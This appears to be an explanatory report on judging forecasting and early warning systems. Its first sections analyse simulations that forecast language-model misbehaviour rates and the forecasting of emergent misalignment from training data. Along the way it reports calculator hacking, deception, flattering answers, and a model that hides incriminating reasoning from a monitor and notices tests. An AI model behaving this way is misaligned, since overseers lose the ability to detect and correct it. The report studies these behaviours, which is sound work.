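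The no-change forecast does about as well on the same 20, with a correlation of 0.87 and a median error also of about 1.5 times. Fabricated facts are always far more common than help for extremists, so any forecast that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation.

#### The win over difficult prompts

The comparison with Challenging Prompts uses an exact test on nine categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favor either one. There are 2⁹, or 512, ways to assign signs to the nine differences, and 24 of them give an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed average, so p = 24/512, or 0.047. If 26 assignments had done so, p would have been above 0.05.

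The Challenging Prompts estimates were also easy for the simulation to beat. To turn a test score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category, with two adjustable numbers, to the results of only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4. That category, sexual content and extremism together account for 97% of the simulation's advantage.

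Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have achieved about 95% of the same improvement over Challenging Prompts. The result is a good reason not to use scores on difficult prompts to estimate how often a model will misbehave, but it is weak evidence on whether simulation predicts better than the last model's rates.

#### The absence of new misbehavior

The third hypothesis held up, because an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The limit of 3 per 100,000 depends on the assumptions that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for the second assumption is the hit on calculator hacking.

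A forecast of "nothing new" was also likely to be right. The researchers know of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT's GPT-5 series, calculator hacking, so the same forecast would have been right for GPT-5.2 too. A release that introduces a new behavior would be a much harder test of the audit.

### Choosing the categories that changed

Williams and colleagues argue that changes in the rates matter most, because a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what will get worse. They predicted each change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels errors common to both. Where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

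Nine of the 13 cases are retrospective. The other four come from the blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. But if we include the categories that changed less, each method got seven of nine directions right for GPT-5.4.

Selecting the behaviors that changed also selects on the outcome, because nobody knows before a release which ones will change. The rates of 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor for all 11. The simulation's estimate was closer for eight of them. For the other nine behaviors, the no-change forecast was closer six times.

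A company looking at a simulation needs to know its precision, which is how often a forecast change turns out to be real. The published rates for harmful content are enough to calculate this. Across the three releases, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of them, including all four for GPT-5.4. This is better evidence for the method than the 92%, because it selects cases using only what the company would have known in advance. The sample is still small, and most of it is retrospective.

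### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of their forecast errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. In a faithful simulation, GPT-5.4 should misbehave about as often in the replays as it did in the real conversations, so any gap must come from the simulation. They then compared replays of GPT-5.4's conversations with replays of GPT-5.2's to see how much the change in users' requests contributed to the errors.

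Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. Without this error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

If they are right, this is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next. But they reached this diagnosis after seeing the outcomes. To confirm it, they would need to forecast another release with the corrected simulation, without changing the simulation again until they had scored the forecasts.

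They also found that rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Replaying only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during the same weeks make this hard to judge.

### Failures a replay won't show

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the rates, much as King and Zeng did for state failures. Until that works, developers still need tests designed to provoke rare failures.

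The study left out conversations with attached files, as well as use through business accounts and outside software that connects to the models. It also simulated only one reply at a time, so it could miss problems that build up over several exchanges. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

Graders also need to recognize misbehavior. To detect deception, they rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, such as a note that a fact is made up. A model whose reasoning left out such notes would seem more honest than it was, both in the simulation and in the later measurements. The forecast could then match the measurements even though both understated how often the model deceives people.

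Outside researchers, who lack OpenAI's data, face larger errors. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most closely tied to tool use and long tasks as for the rest, probably because few people used chatbots that way in 2023.

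### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published such forecasts in several of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would contain no harassment, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The rate later measured in the study was 63 per 100,000. The revised forecast of April 20 was 37, so the more realistic simulation behind it seems to have been less accurate for this one behavior. GPT-5.2's rate of 56 was closer than either forecast.

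OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, estimated the rate for GPT-5.5 at 56 per 100,000 and called the method "still experimental". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, the simulation had since changed so much that the observed rates for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the estimates, so nobody can fairly score that forecast. OpenAI promised to make such scoring a priority for future cards.

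The July card gives a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the apparent drop from 56 between the two cards probably reflects a change in measurement rather than an improvement in the models.

The same card forecasts two significant changes, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a drop of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change. The card also reports a check that doesn't depend on the new model's release, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and found a median error of a factor of 1.2.

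In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the method to coding work inside the company. Such work is harder to replay because the model runs programs and changes files, so another language model had to imitate the tools' responses. Over 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, these counts are compatible with a reduction of about 30% to 70%.

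This forecast is harder to interpret than the earlier ones for ChatGPT. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor used to judge misbehavior. Counting severe flags in real coding work would test the forecast, but the monitor could still miss misbehavior that Astra's reasoning didn't reveal.

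### Forecasting from the training data

Deployment Simulation requires a finished model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict misbehaviour before training, from the data a developer plans to use. Training a model on examples with one narrow flaw, such as bad business advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is often hard to foresee from the examples.

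Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on 32 small datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour before and after training, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. In one question, a user asks the model to agree that investing all their savings in high-risk assets is a smart move. Only one of the four answers flatters the user, and the measure is how often the model picks it.

The forecaster has to give the probability that training a certain model on a certain dataset will significantly increase a certain kind of misbehavior, by more than harmless training data would. It combines four pieces of information in a logistic regression:

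- how often that misbehavior emerged in other training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward it, as judged by a language model that reads a sample
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward whichever misbehavior it encourages most
- how often the model misbehaved in that way before training

To keep the outcomes from the forecaster, the researchers fitted the regression to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets also left out of the fitting. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict those of a newer one. The outcomes came from the researchers' own experiments, so the language models doing the reading are unlikely to have been trained on them. In backtests on public events, the outcomes may be in the training data.

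On 426 test cases, the forecaster had an AUC of 0.80. The best of 17 leading language models had 0.65 when simply asked for a probability, and models asked to predict their own behavior had 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Misbehavior emerged in about 22% of the cases, so a constant forecast of 22% would have a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.172. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134, which is 22% lower than the constant forecast's and so gives a skill score of 22%.

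The regression is useful mostly because it gets the probabilities right. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well from the same four pieces of information (an AUC of 0.785), but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

Chen and colleagues also report 69.7% accuracy on a version of the test in which misbehaviour emerged in half of the cases. At the real rate of 22%, and assuming equal false positive and false negative rates, an alarm from this forecaster would be right about 39% of the time. That could justify examining a dataset more closely, but would hardly justify discarding it.

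This test is stricter than an in-sample test but less strict than forecasting training runs that have not happened yet. The forecaster had no access to the test outcomes, but its designers had already produced them, whereas Howe published a fixed rule for the emergence of induction before training the models used to test it. All 32 datasets also come from three families that the same team built, so the new datasets in this test may resemble the earlier ones more closely than another developer's would.

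Multiple-choice answers also may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real training dataset, and then trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, misbehavior rose least with this filtering for all four models, with one tie. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misbehavior rose by 0.09 with the filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

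## What to require before citing a retrospective result

OpenAI's researchers published the rates behind their forecasts, so readers can work out that assuming no change would have done about as well. Most claims about early warning systems come with far less information. A journalist or policy analyst who wants to cite one usually has only a press release or an abstract and has to ask the developers for the rest.

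### Ten questions for the developers

1. How did you choose the events, and when did you write the rule down? Developers who choose events after running the system can leave out the ones it missed, perhaps without meaning to. The safest source is a list that someone else published before the system existed.

2. Which events in that region and period did you leave out, and why? A count of exclusions shows how far the result could change. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to link the computing power used to train AI systems with the length of the tasks they can complete. Only seven of 62 systems had public figures for both, and none of the 35 with downloadable weights was among them. A trend fitted to the complete records would say nothing about those 35.

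3. How often was the alarm on when nothing happened? Ask for two counts, the quiet periods and the quiet periods with an alarm. They should include near misses, such as a bank run that ended within a week. Where real near misses are scarce, developers can sometimes construct them, as Howe did with training runs in which an ability could not appear.

4. Did the system use the figures people had at the time? If nobody kept the original figures, the developers should at least say how much such figures usually change.

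5. Which version did you test, and when did you last change it? A change made after the last test event may have been a response to that event. The product on sale today may also be a different version from the one with the good record.

6. How many indicators, thresholds and time windows did you try? Developers who kept no count can still describe what they tried and dropped. Without even that, a writer should assume there was a search.

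7. How would a simple rule have done on the same cases? The rule might be the base rate, "no change", or one obvious indicator such as credit growth.

8. How long before each event did the alarm come on? An average can hide alarms that came too late to use, so ask for the shortest lead time too. Also ask for the longest one that counts as a hit. If an alarm may come up to ten years early, many crises will follow one by chance.

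9. How uncertain are the results? The developers should give an interval for each rate and say how many separate episodes the events represent. Five crises that began in the same month may amount to one.

10. Where are your forecasts of events that haven't happened yet? A dated public file is enough, if it includes the periods in which the system forecast nothing. Developers who have no such file can start one today.

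A writer who has time for only one question should ask how often the system gave warnings during quiet periods, because a high false alarm rate can make even a perfect list of hits worthless as evidence of skill. Companies can answer nearly all of these questions without revealing their formula, so trade secrecy rarely justifies a refusal. A refusal limits what anyone else can say about the system's skill, but it doesn't show that the system has none.

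### How strongly to word the result

The example sentences in this table use invented numbers. Each is the strongest claim the test can support if the developers have answered the other questions well.

| Kind of test | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| Selected past events | "It is consistent with these past events." |
| Fit to a full record | "It fits the record from 1970 to 2020, with 20 of 30 crises caught and a false alarm rate of 10%." |
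| Backtest | "With only the data available at each date, it would have caught 15 of 30 crises, with a false alarm rate of 10%." |
| Test on another population | "It also told crises from quiet years in ten countries whose data the developers had not used." |
| Old version run on later events | "The version fixed in 2004 would have given warning of four of the next six crises." |
| Forecasts published in advance, few events | "It gave public warning of two of three crises, too few to show how many it would miss." |
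| Forecasts published in advance, with a score reliably above the reference | "It has predicted better than the reference forecast." |

Whichever sentence applies, the writer should add how well a simple rule did on the same cases, if the developers tested one. The word "predicted" belongs only in the last two rows, where someone made a forecast before the outcome. Even the last row uses the past tense, because a system that has predicted well can stop doing so, as Google Flu Trends did when flu arrived in spring.

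The word "validated" is best avoided, because it can refer to any row of the table and most readers will assume it means the last. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, uses "evaluation" instead, on the grounds that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

### A worked example

Suppose a company announces, "Our index flagged all five financial crises for which we had complete data." The company doesn't say how many crises lacked complete data, how often the index was high in quiet years, or whether it designed the index before or after the five crises.

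Even without answers from the company, readers can calculate that five hits in five events are compatible with a sensitivity of 48%, since a system with that sensitivity would catch all five about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). Even this calculation assumes that the five events are a random sample of crises and that the company didn't use them to build the index.

The writer sends the company some questions. Here are two sets of answers it might give, both consistent with the announcement:

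| | Weak answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in the 25 countries covered | 14, of which 9 lacked data | 6, of which 1 lacked data |
| Quiet country-years with the alarm on | 98 of 245 (40%) | 24 of 475 (5%) |
| Last change to the index | After all five crises | Before all five crises |
| Versions tried | About 60 | 3 |
| Data | Today's revised figures | Figures as first published |
| Simple rule based on credit growth | Not tested | Caught 4 of 5, with 30 false alarms |
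| Shortest lead time | 1 month | 5 months |

#### With the weak answers

The index was on before five crises and in 98 quiet years, so its precision is 5/103, or about 5%. If it would have missed the other nine crises, its sensitivity is 5/14, or 36%.

The five hits could easily be luck. An alarm that is on 40% of the time has a 1% chance of catching five independent crises. If the company tried 60 independent versions, the chance that at least one would catch all five is 46%. The versions were probably similar, which lowers that figure. But the company also adjusted the index after seeing the crises, which makes a perfect record more likely.

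The writer could report the result like this: "The company says its index was high before five past crises. It was also high in 40% of quiet years, and the company left out nine crises for lack of data. It finished designing the index after the crises, so the result does not show that the index can predict new ones." If there is room for only one sentence, the writer should probably not cite the result.

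#### With the good answers

The index raised an alarm before five crises and in 24 quiet years, so its precision was 5/29, or 17%. A crisis began in about 1% of the country-years tested, so an alarm is informative even though most alarms are false.

Suppose the writer also learns that three of the five crises began in the autumn of 2008. A cautious writer can count those three as one, leaving three independent episodes. A 5% alarm would catch all three by luck about once in 8,000 tries, or once in 2,700 if the company picked the best of three versions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But three hits in three are compatible with a sensitivity of only 29%, so the index could still miss most future crises.

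The comparison with credit growth is less impressive, because the index caught only one more crisis and raised six fewer false alarms. That difference is too small to show that the index is better. To justify charging for it when credit figures are free, the company would need to test it on more crises or have a longer record of false alarms.

A writer could fairly report the result in these words: "A version of the index fixed before the crises would have given warning of five of the six, and data were missing for the sixth. About one alarm in six was right, and a simple rule based on credit growth did nearly as well." If the company had published its alarms as they happened, the writer could replace "would have given" with "gave".

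### Standards for medical models

Medical researchers already have checklists that cover many of the same questions. TRIPOD+AI, the guideline by Collins and colleagues, lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses conventional statistics or machine learning. The items include the dates of the data, who was eligible, how the researchers handled missing data, how they chose any threshold, the number of people with and without the outcome, and confidence intervals for the model's performance.

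In the worked example, a company that followed this guideline would have had to disclose the nine missing crises and the 245 quiet years. But TRIPOD+AI covers only what authors report. Authors can satisfy the registration item by stating that they did not register the study, and the protocol item by stating that they did not prepare a protocol. A paper can therefore follow the whole checklist and still describe a bad study.

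*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions for judging the quality of a model's development and 18 for judging how it was tested. They include whether the exclusions left a representative dataset, whether the model's inputs would be available when people use it, whether the researchers avoided leakage, and whether they tested the model only on the data used to build it. With the weak answers, the financial index would fail the last question and probably the one about representativeness too.

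If developers balanced their data so that events were as common as non-events, an assessor using PROBAST+AI also asks whether they tested the model on data without that adjustment. The assessor checks whether the people who decided the outcomes did so without seeing the model's inputs. For a financial index, that would mean whoever decides whether a troubled merger counts as a crisis shouldn't know whether the alarm was on.

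Neither checklist has an item for how many versions the developers tried or for comparison with a simple reference forecast, and neither requires forecasts published in advance. TRIPOD+AI calls for a description of every step of building the model, but that description may omit the number of versions. A writer assessing an early warning system should therefore use these checklists in addition to the ten questions, not instead of them.

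### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before doing a study, so that readers can tell what the researchers decided in advance. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend it for AI research, where conferences and journals do not require it. They acknowledge that it can make projects longer and more stressful, but report that researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

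*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage form. Before training a model, researchers state what they will predict, which data they will use, how they will measure success and which simpler models they will compare theirs with. After finishing the model but before testing it, they record its final details, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already had access to the test data.

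The first stage matters because the choice of what to predict can determine how good a model looks. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right nearly 100% of the time, mostly because few posts are. With the same data, a model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation.

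They also watched six PhD students use the form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Afterward they asked the students what they would do if the model did worse on the test data than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changing the model and going back to the test data, even though they had just spent more than an hour with a form designed to prevent this. Doing so would make the final result look better than it should unless they reported every attempt. Six students are too few to estimate how common this practice is.

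Preregistration is also much weaker when the test events are already famous. An economist can file a plan today to test an index on the 2008 crisis, but people have already seen the test data. The plan can still prevent the economist from changing the threshold after a bad result.

### How often researchers comply

Publishing a checklist seems to have little immediate effect on reporting quality. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared 214 abstracts on AI models in orthopedic surgery from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after.

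| Abstract includes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of performance | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| The number of events | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Performance with confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| A registration number | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Authors nearly always name a performance measure but seldom say how uncertain the result is. One person did all the scoring, the full papers may contain more than the abstracts, and many of the later studies were probably under way before the guideline appeared.

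Reviews of full papers also find large gaps in reporting. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies of models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. On average, machine learning studies fully reported 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items. Studies with conventional models reported 38.1% of the items in the older TRIPOD checklist. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the checklists differ. Nearly all the studies also came out in 2020 and 2021, before TRIPOD+AI was published in 2024. But the older checklist had existed since 2015, and only 16 of the 53 studies reported following it.

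Registration and protocols are especially rare. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* found that 98% of the cancer studies it reviewed did not say where to find a protocol, and 96% gave no information about registration.

Compliance figures also depend on how strictly a review scores the items. Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if a paper reported every part of it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a common scoring system to make these figures easier to compare.

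Ratings of a study's quality also depend on who does the rating. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* collected 139 reviews that had used the original PROBAST to rate risk of bias. High-risk ratings were common and stayed roughly stable over time, but agreement between raters was low. A writer who cites such a rating should therefore also name the specific fault behind it, such as testing the model on the data used to build it, so that readers can check it themselves.

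### When events are too rare to wait for

Requiring proof from future events looks hopeless for many disasters. If an event happens once every two years, the 29 straight hits needed to show a sensitivity above 90% would take 58 years, and a single miss would lengthen the wait.

Showing that a system has some skill takes much less time if its alarm is seldom on. Suppose the alarm is on 5% of the time and the system catches 60% of events. About four events will occur in eight years. An alarm with no skill would have a 1.4% chance of catching at least two of the four, while this system would have an 82% chance. Eight years of published forecasts would therefore probably be enough to show that the alarm is better than guessing. They would not show that it beats a simple rule, or that it is safe to relax precautions when the alarm is off.

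Developers can shorten the wait further in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption.

*Pooling regions.* Ten regions that each have one event every two years produce 29 events in about six years. Pooling those events assumes that the system works equally well in every region and that the events are independent. If each shock hits three regions, and the system catches all three events or none, each shock counts as only one independent test, and 29 shocks take about 17 years. A pooled figure can also hide a local failure. A system that catches 27 of 29 events has a sensitivity of 93%, but both misses could be in the reader's own region.

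A developer can have the system forecast milder or intermediate events. Credit crunches, for example, are more common than banking crises, so the developer can test forecasts of them sooner. Suppose one crunch in five turns into a crisis. A forecast that gives a country a 40% chance of a crunch then implies an 8% chance of a crisis, well above a base rate of 2%.

Crunches that are easy to forecast may be the ones that governments also see coming and contain. If only one in 20 of those becomes a crisis, the chance of a crisis is 2%, and the forecast gives no information about crises. Skill at forecasting common events does not always extend to damaging ones. Earthquake models that accurately forecast aftershocks in California predicted too few earthquakes on the days when the main sequences began.

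The system should give probabilities, which can be tested even if they are never high enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose a system gives one country in ten a 10% chance of a crisis each year, and the rest about 1%. An alarm set at 50% would never sound, so the system would appear to miss every crisis. But if its forecasts are right, over ten years and 50 countries the higher-risk group should have about five crises in its 50 country-years. If every country-year really had the base rate of 2%, that group would have five or more crises only 0.3% of the time.

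This calculation assumes that the country-years are independent, which they wouldn't be in a global crisis. It also tests only the probabilities that the system has given, so a good record at 10% doesn't show that a first forecast of 70% is right.

Outsiders could run blinded tests. A central bank, for example, could hold old records with the names and dates removed, some from before crises and some from quiet years. Developers would submit a finished system, and the bank would run it and publish the score. Hofman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in machine learning competitions, where the organizers keep the test outcomes secret.

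The test works only if neither the developers nor the system can recognize the cases. An economist may recognize the 2008 crisis from the shape of the curves, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of it. Even if neither recognizes it, the developers' knowledge of 2008 may have shaped the system's design. Newly digitized records of obscure crises from a century ago would make a better test, if banks then failed for reasons similar to today's. The organizers should also limit each developer to one attempt, or count the attempts, because developers can fit a system even to a secret test by trying repeatedly.

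### Acting before the evidence is good

Someone responsible for preventing a famine or a financial crisis could object that meeting these requirements takes too long. If preparation is cheap and the disaster is terrible, waiting for proof may do more harm than acting on a warning that proves worthless. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take a similar position on AI. They want much stricter research standards, but maintain that AI governance has to react in the meantime because the effects on society are so large.

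The objection holds for many decisions. Suppose a finance ministry can spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent $300 million of losses if a crisis came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis is above 10/300, or 3.3%.

The ministry has an index with an unproven record and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it works. If it works, an alarm means a 29% chance of a crisis. If it doesn't, the chance is the base rate of 2%. As long as the alarm would be on equally often in both cases, the chance of a crisis after an alarm is

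0.1 × 29% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.7%

The ministry should prepare, even though it believes the index is probably useless. It would be wrong to tell the public that the index predicts crises.

The quality of the evidence still matters to the decision. If the ministry thought the index had less than about a 5% chance of working, the chance of a crisis after an alarm would be below 3.3%, and preparing would no longer be worth the money. High stakes alone don't make an unproven alarm useful either. If preparations cost only $3 million, they would pay for themselves whenever the chance of a crisis was above 1%, and the ministry should then prepare every year, with or without an alarm.

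The calculation also leaves out some harms of false alarms. Officials may stop responding after several of them, and a public warning about banks could start the run it was meant to prevent. Some measures are also hard to reverse, so evacuating a city requires much more evidence than buying extra grain that a country will eat anyway.

Governments can also do harm by treating a weak result as an established one. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a 2010 economics paper which reported that growth falls sharply when a country's debt is high. Some critics argue that European governments relied on it to justify austerity. Researchers who later tried to replicate the result found errors in the calculations and no consistent relationship between debt and growth. The paper was therefore not a sound reason for austerity, though there may have been others.

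Being honest about weak evidence doesn't have to delay a decision. Costa asks a lot of anyone who publishes a dated forecast about AI, including a fixed plan for testing the forecasting method on past data, but adds that this "does not require waiting for perfect measurement". Forecasters only have to show where their data end and extrapolation begins. The ministry can likewise say that it is preparing because preparing costs little and the index might be right.

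The ministry should also record each alarm, the probability assigned and its response before the outcome is known. Successful preparations will make some correct alarms look false, so the record should include signs of trouble that appear before the ministry intervenes, such as a sudden outflow of deposits.
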